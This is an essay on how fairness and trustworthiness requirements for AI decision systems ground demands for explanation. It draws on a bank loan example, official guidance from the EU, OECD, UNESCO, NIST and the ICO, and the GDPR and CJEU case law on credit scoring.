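# How fairness and trustworthiness requirements for AI systems ground demands for explanation

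## What fairness, trustworthiness and explanation mean for an AI system

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who make them. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a developer runs a program on records of past cases to produce a model, a rule for predicting how a new case will turn out. Some models are so large that nobody, including the developer, can follow how they turn a person's data into a result.

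An explanation is information that someone gives to a particular person so that the person understands why a system, or one of its decisions, is as it is. A system is explainable if it allows such explanations, and explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that guidelines and policy documents contain many calls for XAI because their writers assume it is central to making AI fair, trustworthy and justified. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each of those words means and on who is asking.

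### A refused loan

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's scoring model, which a developer trained on records of earlier borrowers, uses her income, debts, credit history and postcode to estimate a 74 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank's rule is to lend at 80 per cent or above. A loan officer, who can override the score, sees it and refuses her the loan. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

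Several people now want to know different things about this refusal or the model behind it. Most of the list below follows Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), who work through a similar case in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*.

- The applicant wants the main reasons for the refusal and some idea of what she could change so that the next decision goes her way, which researchers call recourse. She may also suspect a mistake and want grounds for having this decision revoked, which is a matter of contestability.
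- The loan officer wants to know whether the recommendation is sound for this applicant. One way to help is to show the officer earlier applicants who resembled her and got the same result.
- The bank's auditor arrives once the model exists and, as *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the role, checks at intervals whether it still works.
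- The regulator wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law, for instance the law against sex discrimination.
- The developer wants to know where the model is more and less confident, in order to improve it.

People other than the applicant and the officer may also need an explanation of a single decision. In the payment-fraud system that *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines, compliance officers and regulators need to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment, long after the event.

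### Sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot know the reasons for its decisions. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) traces opacity to deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

All of them can be present in the loan case. The bank may keep its formula secret to protect it from competitors, or because applicants who knew the formula could game it. If the bank gave her the code, she would learn nothing unless she could read code. Even someone who reads code fluently may not be able to follow the whole model. The fraud system just mentioned adds up the results of 250 decision trees, each a branching series of questions up to six deep. One tree is easy to follow, but a tree of that depth has up to 64 end points, so the whole model has up to 16,000. A list of every relevant branch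 would hardly be a reason in the ordinary sense.

The remedies differ accordingly. Publication ends secrecy but does not reduce complexity. An expert can explain the system to an applicant who lacks the training to understand it, provided the bank gives the expert access. The bank can address complexity by choosing a simpler model from the start or by applying a method that approximates the complicated one.

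### What an explanation can be about

A global explanation describes a whole model, while a local explanation concerns a single decision. The bank would be giving a global explanation if it said, "Across all applications, income carries half the weight in the score." Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the two can diverge, since a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. The applicant who hears only the global explanation could then misunderstand why she was refused, even though the explanation is true of the model as a whole.

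Feature attribution, a common form of local explanation, scores how much each input contributed to the output. In this case it might read, "Your short credit history accounts for 40 per cent of the refusal and your card debt for 25 per cent." The best-known methods are LIME, which builds a simple model that approximates the system near the case and uses that model's weights as the scores, and SHAP, which averages how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the others.

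A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision: "If your income had been €5,000 a year higher, the bank would have approved the loan." *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses nearly the same sentence and describes how a program usually finds such an explanation. The program searches for an altered version of the application that flips the result while staying as close as possible to the original. Somebody has to choose how to measure closeness. There is also never just one counterfactual explanation, since a smaller loan or a longer credit history might also have changed the decision, so the bank has some choice over which true explanation to give the applicant.

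A justification gives reasons why a rule, a model or a decision is acceptable, whereas an explanation of the kinds above describes how a result came about. The bank might justify the refusal by saying, "We lend only where the chance of repayment is at least 80 per cent, because below that level too many borrowers end up with debts they cannot carry. We have checked your income and debts, and based on those your chance is 74 per cent." This justification is incomplete because the model also uses her postcode, and the bank would owe her a reason for that too.

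Górski illustrates the difference with a judge. We expect a ruling to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of the judge's neural activity or stray thoughts. An account of the policy behind a model and its decisions contains much the same material, and need not reveal the model's inner workings. Górski takes its contents from European data protection guidance: which categories of data the bank uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds its profile of an applicant, why that profile is relevant, and how it feeds into the decision.

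Writers disagree on how explanation and justification are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which also covers why the decision is right and just. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) separates the two, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument. In that layout, a claim rests on data, a warrant licenses the step from data to claim, and a backing supports the warrant. In the loan example, the applicant's figures are the data, the 80 per cent rule is the warrant, and the authority behind the rule is the backing. A feature attribution covers some of the data and how they were weighed, but not why the rule uses 80 per cent or who decided on it.

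So a bank can show that a decision is indefensible by explaining it accurately. Górski's sample attribution, in which an applicant's age of 55 accounts for 40 per cent of a rejection, is arguably an example.

### Fairness in outcomes and in procedure

Group fairness means that some statistic of the decisions is equal across groups. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the bank, and 700 of the women and 800 of the men would repay.

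Equal approval rates require the bank to approve the same share of each group. If equal numbers of men and women apply and it lends to 600 men, it must lend to 600 women. Equal true positive rates concern only the people who would repay. If the bank approves 630 of the 700 women who would repay, it must approve 720 of the 800 men who would, which is 90 per cent of each group. A third standard requires a score to mean the same thing for both groups. Among women to whom the model gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying, 80 per cent should repay, and the same should hold for men. These standards can conflict when groups repay at different rates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes part of the dispute over them to writers who never state what they think fairness requires.

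An auditor can check any of the three from a list of each applicant's score, decision, repayment and sex, without inspecting the model itself. But the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so their repayments have to be estimated.

Even if the bank's figures are equal on every count, the applicant may still have a complaint. Perhaps a clerk entered her debts twice, or the bank waived its rule last week for somebody just like her, or nobody at the branch will hear an objection. These are matters of procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made, including its grounds, its consistency and the chance to object. Huang and Grote describe part of this idea when they say that people want grounds to believe that a process follows the rules for such decisions and rests on legitimate considerations. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a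 Human Being to a Percentage'*, argue that information about the process matters in justifying a decision, and that algorithmic systems in their basic form do not supply it.

Illegitimate considerations can be hard to spot because of proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected trait. For example, a postcode may reveal a good deal about ethnicity, so if a bank leaves ethnicity out of its model but keeps the postcode, ethnicity may still influence its decisions.

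The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates comparative complaints (you treated me worse than him) from non-comparative ones (you treated me worse than you ought to treat anybody). On some non-comparative views, a process is unfair simply because it is obscure, so a demand for explanation follows more or less directly from fairness. If fairness instead consists in equal statistics, an explanation is at best one way of finding out whether the system is fair, and the auditor's list is another.

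### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system or organisation they are willing to depend on, though philosophers dispute what else it involves. Trustworthiness is the property that makes trust in a system or organisation warranted, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, use two cases to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In one, a judge greatly trusts a racist system that assesses defendants. In the other, an elderly driver knows that a navigation system works very reliably but is too suspicious of new technology to trust it. Small changes to these cases also separate trust and trustworthiness from reliance. If the judge's court has not yet put the system into service, there is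 trust without trustworthiness or reliance. If the driver leaves the device switched off and uses a paper map, the system is trustworthy but neither trusted nor relied on. In the earlier bank example, reliance would occur alone if a branch's rules obliged the loan officer to follow every score from a model that the officer rightly considered untrustworthy.

A deployer should want appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. More trust does not guarantee this, and with a bad model it would make things worse.

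Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would have good justification for believing that it does. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, but say that a hiring system must be fair to meet this condition, so fairness is part of trustworthiness in such cases. Because the definition also depends on the person's justification, the same system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. For example, a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. Explanations are relevant to this justification because understanding a system is one way to gain good reason to believe that it works, though a long record of tested accuracy might be another.

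### From requirement to explanation

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, offer a model of how explanations are supposed to work. It starts with five classes of stakeholders: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The loan officer is a user and the applicant an affected party. The auditor has no separate class, though Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete. Each class has desiderata, their word for interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands. Users want to adjust their trust to what a system deserves, affected parties want fairness, and regulators call for trustworthiness.

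A desideratum prompts someone to use an explainability method. The method yields information, the information helps a person understand the system, and the understanding affects whether the desideratum is satisfied. Context, such as time pressure or how much is at stake, influences the last two steps. It helps to add a link near the start, following a suggestion that *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) takes up, that an explanation answers one or more questions a stakeholder has. The inference from fairness or trustworthiness to explanation then becomes a chain:

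requirement → question someone must be able to answer → information → understanding → requirement met

To check the requirement that the bank not discriminate by sex, the regulator might ask whether the bank approves women who would repay as often as men who would repay. A comparison of the two rates could provide the information. The regulator has to understand what the comparison does and does not establish, and then the bank either satisfies the requirement or has to change something. None of these steps requires the information to describe the inside of the model. In a fairness case of their own, Langer and colleagues mention the influence of protected attributes on the outputs and a contrast between the treatment of different groups as possible kinds of information.

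A demand for explanation can fail at any stage. The bank may take "fair" to mean equal approval rates when the applicant meant that her postcode should not count, or she may never ask because she does not know that a model was involved. If she asks whether being a woman made a difference, she may receive only a list of weights for income, debt and postcode, because sex was never an input. The explanation method may also misdescribe the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) separates producing factual information about a model from a person's interpretation of it. Interpretation can fail even when the information is correct, as when the applicant receives accurate weights but does not understand what it means for a factor to account for 40 per cent of a refusal.

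Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. Fairness is satisfied substantially if the system is in fact fair, and epistemically if the person concerned can judge whether it is. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction. Sometimes they contribute to substantial satisfaction as a result, as when a loan officer can decide more autonomously because she understands a recommendation. The connection is looser for fairness. An applicant may understand that the model marked her down for her postcode, but her understanding doesn't stop the model from doing the same to others.

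This helps identify the problem when an explanation leaves someone dissatisfied. If the person still cannot judge whether the system is fair, the problem is in the question, the information or its presentation, and a better explanation might fix it. Once the person correctly judges that the system is unfair, further explanation will not help, and the bank has to retrain the model, drop an input or reconsider the loan.

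## What official guidance on trustworthy AI says about explanation

Public bodies in Europe, the United States and elsewhere have published guidance on trustworthy AI, and all the main documents call for explanation. None is binding law, but legislators, standards bodies and companies have borrowed heavily from them. Each document gives a reason for recommending explanation, often in only a sentence or two.

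The best-known official guidance is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group that the Commission had set up the year before. Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it last revised in May 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute,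 the national institute for AI, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions in 2020.

### Explanation as a condition of contesting a decision

The EU expert group starts from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It divides fairness into a substantive side, which covers the just distribution of benefits and costs and freedom from unfair bias, and a procedural side, which covers people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. The group derives a demand for explanation from the procedural side alone.

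1. A fair procedure lets people contest decisions and obtain redress.
2. To do that, they must be able to identify who is accountable for the decision, and the process behind it must be explicable.
3. So a fair procedure requires an explicable process.

The argument supports a narrower claim than "fair AI must be explainable". If the refused applicant complains that the bank approves too few of the women who would repay, her complaint is about substantive fairness, and this passage doesn't imply that she needs an explanation to make it.

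The second step also depends on the complaint. If a clerk entered her debts twice, she needs to see the figures the bank holds on her, and an account of how the model weighs debt against income would not help. If she objects to the use of her postcode, she needs to know that the postcode was an input.

"Explicable" is a broad word here too. The expert group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such cases it suggests other "explicability measures", such as keeping records that let someone trace a decision, allowing audits, and being open about what the system can and cannot do. A bank could therefore satisfy the principle without giving the applicant a feature attribution.

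The group turns its principles into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Explanation falls under transparency. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it reaches decisions, in time to use it and at a level they can understand. The organisation should also explain how much the system influences its decisions and why it uses the system. For example, the bank would have to tell the applicant that a loan officer can override the score, which no analysis of the model would reveal.

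UNESCO grounds the need for explanation in human rights law, arguing that a lack of transparency can keep people from challenging a decision effectively and may thereby infringe their rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It asks that people have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights and freedoms, and that they be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The second request matters as much as the first, because an explanation is of little use to people who have nobody to take it to.

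The OECD has changed its wording on what information people need to challenge an AI system's output. In 2019, it said that people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Its current text separates understanding an output from challenging it. Organisations should give plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic "where feasible and useful", so that affected people can understand the output. Under a separate item, they should also give information that enables people to challenge the output. This item doesn't include the "feasible and useful" condition or specify what the information should be.

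The OECD describes the revision as a clarification, but the current text no longer implies that a person must know a model's logic to contest its result. Suppose the bank cannot say how its model arrived at 74 per cent. Under the old wording, it seemed unable to give the applicant what she needed to object, whereas now it should still give her information she can use, perhaps the data it used, the 80 per cent rule and the name of a reviewer.

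### Explanation as a source of trust

The expert group's other reason, given in its account of the principle of explicability, is that explicability is crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems. This argument concerns different people from the one about contestation. The user in the bank is the loan officer, and an explanation that would make the officer trust the score may be of no use to the applicant. The measure of success also differs, because under this argument an explanation succeeds if it makes people trust a system more, even if the system does not deserve their trust.

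Other bodies make similar claims about trust, often to encourage adoption. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the expert group expected an ethical approach to increase user trust and lead to wider uptake. In its preamble, the OECD calls trust a key enabler of digital transformation. UNESCO lists building trust as one aim of transparency, along with public scrutiny that can reduce corruption and discrimination.

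A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, goes further and reports a growing view that without sufficient explainability AI cannot become a trusted technology in decision-making. Its example is a refused loan, which the system must explain "to ensure decisions aren't biased or arbitrary". But explaining a single refusal cannot ensure that. The explanation might reveal an arbitrary factor in that applicant's case, but a difference in how the bank treats women and men would show up only across many cases.

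In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, NIST is more careful and presents its premise openly as an assumption that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This may be true of a nervous driver with a good navigation system, but not of an applicant who correctly suspects that the bank's model is unfair and would perceive more risk if she understood it better. NIST also claims that transparency raises confidence by improving understanding, but understanding a bad system ought to lower confidence in it.

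NIST makes a better argument in the same chapter, which is that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. On this view, an explanation is evidence about whether a system has these properties, and it may show that the system lacks them. How much explanation is needed depends on the property. The auditor can compare approval rates using only the list of past decisions, but would find it harder to tell from that list whether the model will still work when the economy changes.

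### Explanation for the people who run and check systems

NIST's remaining reasons are that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and that they lend themselves to more thorough documentation, audit and governance. These benefits go first to developers and overseers rather than to the applicant.

NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. In the loan case, transparency would cover the fact that the bank ran its model and got 74 per cent, explainability would cover how the model combined income, debts and other inputs, and interpretability would cover the reasons for this applicant's score and what it means for her loan. Much of what the applicant would call an explanation is therefore interpretability in NIST's terms.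 *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025) instead uses "explainability" for whether a human can understand an explanation of an algorithm's outcomes, so two organisations can both promise explainability and mean quite different things.

An earlier NIST paper, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn, Fontana and colleagues, sets conditions for a good explanation. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its explanations should be understandable to their intended audience and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

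The middle two conditions can conflict. A complete printout of a large model would be accurate, but an applicant could not understand it. The explanation "your credit history was too short" is clear but leaves out most of what the model did. The last condition concerns safety more than explanation. If the bank trained its model only on salaried borrowers, the system should flag a self-employed applicant as a case it cannot assess.

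The ICO, the British regulator, bases the need for explanation on accountability. In *The principles to follow*, it argues that AI systems increasingly stand in for responsible humans, but individuals cannot hold a system directly accountable for the consequences of what it does. The organisation must therefore consider the system's effects beforehand, so that it can explain to people that the use of AI will not harm their wellbeing. This is an odd explanation, because it fixes in advance what the person will conclude. An organisation that considered the effects honestly might find that its system does harm some people, and it should then change the system.

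### The "fairness explanation"

The British guidance is unusual in making fairness a type of explanation. It sets out six:

- a rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision;
- a responsibility explanation says who developed and runs the system and whom to ask for a review;
- a data explanation covers what data went into the decision;
- a fairness explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the person received equitable treatment;
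- a safety and performance explanation covers accuracy, reliability and security;
- an impact explanation covers the effects on individuals and society.

A fairness explanation for the refused applicant might read: "Among applicants who would repay, we approve 90 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men. We also ran your application again as if you were a man, and the result was the same." The first sentence gives an outcome statistic and the second reports a test, but neither describes how the model works.

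The Alan Turing Institute explicitly defines explanation broadly. In its view, an adequate explanation has to confirm that the outcome meets criteria the organisation set during design and demonstrate that the particular decision is fair. Explanation therefore includes justifying a result as well as describing how it came about. On this usage, fairness requires explanation almost by definition, because the explanation is the evidence of fairness.

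The weak point is that the bank picks the criteria and runs the tests. If the applicant worries that her postcode stands in for her ethnicity, equal figures for women and men do not address that concern. Rerunning her application with a different sex also proves little if sex was never an input to the model and the model relies on proxies instead.

| Document | Ground for explanation | Who should receive it | What it should cover |
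|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, guidelines (2019) | Contestation, as part of fairness; users' trust | Affected people and users; also regulators and researchers | The decision process, the system's purpose and limits and, where possible, the decision |
| OECD, Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | Understanding; contestation | Stakeholders in general; people affected, especially adversely | Capabilities and limits; data, factors and logic where feasible and useful; whatever a challenge requires |
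| UNESCO, Recommendation (2021) | Human rights and remedy; public scrutiny; liability; trust | People whose rights, freedoms or safety a decision affects | Reasons for the decision; inputs, outputs and workings; safety or fairness measures |
| Phillips and colleagues, for NIST (2021) | Trust; safety, through limits on use | The system's intended audience | Reasons for outputs or processes |
| NIST, framework (2023) | Insight into trustworthiness; debugging, audit and governance | Operators, overseers and users | How the system works and why it made a prediction |
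| ICO and Alan Turing Institute (2020) | Accountability; fairness | Individuals affected by a decision | Rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, impact |

### Component or means

NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. On this list, explainability is a component of trustworthiness, so a system without it is to that extent less trustworthy, however well it performs. NIST also calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. But NIST wants explainability for reasons such as debugging and audit, which make it a means to other ends. The EU guidelines also treat explainability as both a component and a means. It is part of one of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI,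 and it enables people to contest a system's decisions.

The choice of reading makes little difference until requirements conflict. Suppose the bank can choose between two models and, as before, 700 women and 800 men among the applicants would repay. A simple model approves 85 per cent of each group. A complex one approves 92 per cent with no more bad loans, but nobody can follow how it works. With the complex model, the bank would lend to another 49 women and 56 men who would repay.

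If explainability is a component, the bank must weigh 105 good loans against the loss of explainability, and that loss counts whatever else the bank does to compensate. If explainability is a means, the bank should first ask what purpose it served and whether something else could serve that purpose. The auditor's list is enough to compare women's and men's approval rates. Developers can look for faults by testing the model on altered applications. An applicant may be able to object if she has her data, the lending rule and a reviewer with the power to change the decision. If substitutes like these served every purpose, the bank would have no loss to weigh against the 105 loans.

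Reading the guidance as treating explanation as a means to other ends does not always favour the complex model. If some applicants cannot contest a loan refusal without knowing how the model reached it, giving up explanation also takes away their ability to contest it. Someone who thinks every applicant is owed a fair procedure will not accept extra loans to other people as compensation.

The guidance offers limited help with such choices. NIST says that an analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, which depends on the values at play. It mentions conflicts between interpretability and predictive accuracy, and between interpretability and privacy. The privacy conflict can also arise in the loan case, because showing an officer earlier applicants who resembled this one reveals those people's finances. The EU expert group says the need for explicability depends on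 context and on how serious an erroneous output would be.

UNESCO allows explainability to be balanced against privacy, safety or security, but it comes closer than the others to setting a minimum. It says people should get a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effect on them is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. It also asks organisations to justify their choice of an AI method as appropriate, proportionate and scientifically sound. The bank would need to do this before any question arose about a single refusal.

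### From guidance to checklists, standards and recitals

The expert group tested an assessment list with organisations between June and December 2019 and published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Its questions on explainability cover whether they have explained the system's decisions to users and whether they regularly survey users to see if they understand. The bank could answer yes to both based on what it tells its loan officers. The argument from fairness was about the people who need to contest decisions, and these questions don't cover them.

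The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness more abstractly. Their 2022 vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. Under these definitions, whether a trustworthy system must be explainable depends on whether its stakeholders expect explanations. In 2025, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254.

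In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of the EU AI Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The request covers ten areas, including record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and information for users, but none is devoted to explainability or fairness. It covers explanation mostly as information that a system's supplier gives to the organisation using it.

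Recital 27 of the AI Act restates the seven requirements from the expert group's guidelines as non-binding principles. Recitals state a law's purposes but, unlike its articles, create no duties of their own. Transparency still includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", but the recital describes fairness in terms of diversity, equal access and the avoidance of unlawful discrimination, and does not mention contesting decisions. The older argument about contesting decisions appears in recital 59, on law enforcement, where the legislators warn that systems that are insufficiently transparent, explainable and documented could hamper the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial.

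Governments outside the EU have also turned the guidance into rules in different ways. Giardini and Fischer (2024), in *AI Transparency and Explainability*, compared AI rules around the world with the OECD's principle on transparency and explainability. They found that governments share two concerns, AI that passes for human and AI whose workings nobody can see, but address them with different requirements.

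Several of the documents are changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the task, and NIST says the revision is in progress. NIST's *Measure*, part of the practical handbook that accompanies the framework, will change afterwards. The revision could well alter the section on fairness, which opens with equality and equity. The section on explainability might stay the same, since NIST never based it on fairness.

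The British guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened the country's rules on automated decisions. Since revising its AI principles in 2024, the OECD has also published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI.

### "Trustworthy" as a policy label

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU has come to treat "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". The Act sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and legislators present systems that meet those requirements as trustworthy. But experts can find a risk acceptable even when the people exposed to it lack good reason to trust the system and those who run it. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's picture of trust is too simple. They doubt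 that the EU can produce trust among citizens in this way, and warn that people may end up trusting AI more or less than it deserves.

If trustworthiness means acceptable risk, a deployer has reason to explain a system only as far as explaining it lowers the risk. A bank's model might then count as trustworthy even if an applicant has no idea why she was refused.

A second criticism came from a member of the expert group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry, and held that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. He also reported that the group had dropped its "non-negotiable" red lines, such as one against lethal autonomous weapons, under pressure from other members.

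The documents give some support to the commercial part of this charge. The draft guidelines promised wider uptake, and the OECD wants to turn trustworthiness into a "competitive parameter" in the global marketplace. But a commercial motive does not make a requirement empty, since applicants can contest a bank's refusals even if the bank allows this in order to win customers. The motive is more troubling when the bank can choose which explanation to give, because it helps sales to offer a reassuring explanation rather than one that exposes a proxy.

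Defenders reply to the complaint about machines that the guidelines apply trustworthiness to all the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself, so the bank and its staff have to be trustworthy, as well as the model. On the missing red lines, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presents the guidelines as one stage in a continuing effort to find a suitable way of governing AI. Smuha coordinated the expert group, which also had to write policy and investment recommendations. The AI Act, a binding law that came later, prohibits some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring.

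This is a better answer to Metzinger than to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who criticise the Act. A defender of the Act can reply to them that regulators need thresholds they can check, and that the Act counts threats to fundamental rights among its risks, so "acceptable" covers more than physical safety. That is a fair defence of regulating by risk, but it gives the applicant no reason of her own to trust the bank's model.

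## What laws and courts require to be explained

Several laws require organisations to give people some information about decisions made about them, and courts and regulators can enforce these duties. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and how much the organisation must say. The main one in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

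### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three situations in which the GDPR permits such decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person have a human intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention explanation.

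Articles 13, 14 and 15 require an organisation to disclose that it makes such automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when the person asks what data the organisation holds and what it does with it.

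The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which mentions a right to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) recounts that lawyers argued for years about whether this mention created a right, since recitals are not binding.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argue that the GDPR contains no right to explanation in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They note that the legislators considered including one but left it out of the binding text. They also argue that because Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is any decision to explain, "the logic involved" must mean how the system works in general, including in Article 15, which uses the same words. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information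 must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least allow her to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

On the sceptical reading, the bank could send every refused applicant the same letter, saying that it scores people on income, debts, credit history and postcode, while on the other reading it would have to tell each of them something about their own case.

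Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves many decisions out. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted the right would be effective for this reason, and that the provision's predecessor had gone unused in practice. A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer rubber-stamp every score, because European regulators require human involvement to be more than a token. But if the officer weighs each case, the special duties on automated decisions no longer apply, even though the score may still have largely determined the outcome.

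### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a consumer credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

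In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The agency then has to meet the GDPR's duties as well. If the score had not counted as a decision, neither company would have owed the consumer much, because the lender didn't know how the score came about and SCHUFA, the agency that did know, would have decided nothing.

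The judgment settled who has to explain a decision but left open how much they have to explain. According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had called for reasons for the particular result as well as the factors in the process and their overall importance, because both help a person to contest the decision. Górski cites two national courts that had required less. An appeal court in Amsterdam ordered a company to disclose only the aggregate weights, which describe all cases together, and an Austrian court ruled similarly.

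### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK was refused despite having a good credit score. CK took the matter to the data protection authority. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved or to explain properly why it couldn't.

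That left open what the agency had to hand over. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce the earlier decision, asked the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling.

The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A general account of credit scoring would not have been enough in CK's case. It would have fitted a good score and a refusal equally well, so CK could not have learned from it why the two occurred together. The bank in the loan example would have to explain how this applicant's income, debts, credit history and postcode led to 74 per cent. This largely settles the old dispute. People subject to decisions under Article 22 have a right to an explanation of the individual decision, and that right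 rests on Article 15, which is binding, rather than on the recital.

Under the ruling, a company cannot meet the requirement to explain by handing over the algorithm, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to the customer who receives it. This part of the ruling also means that a customer who wants an expert to check the formula cannot insist on getting it.

The court also said it "could" be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this. Such information is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A person who knows what would have changed a decision may still not know whether it was wrong.

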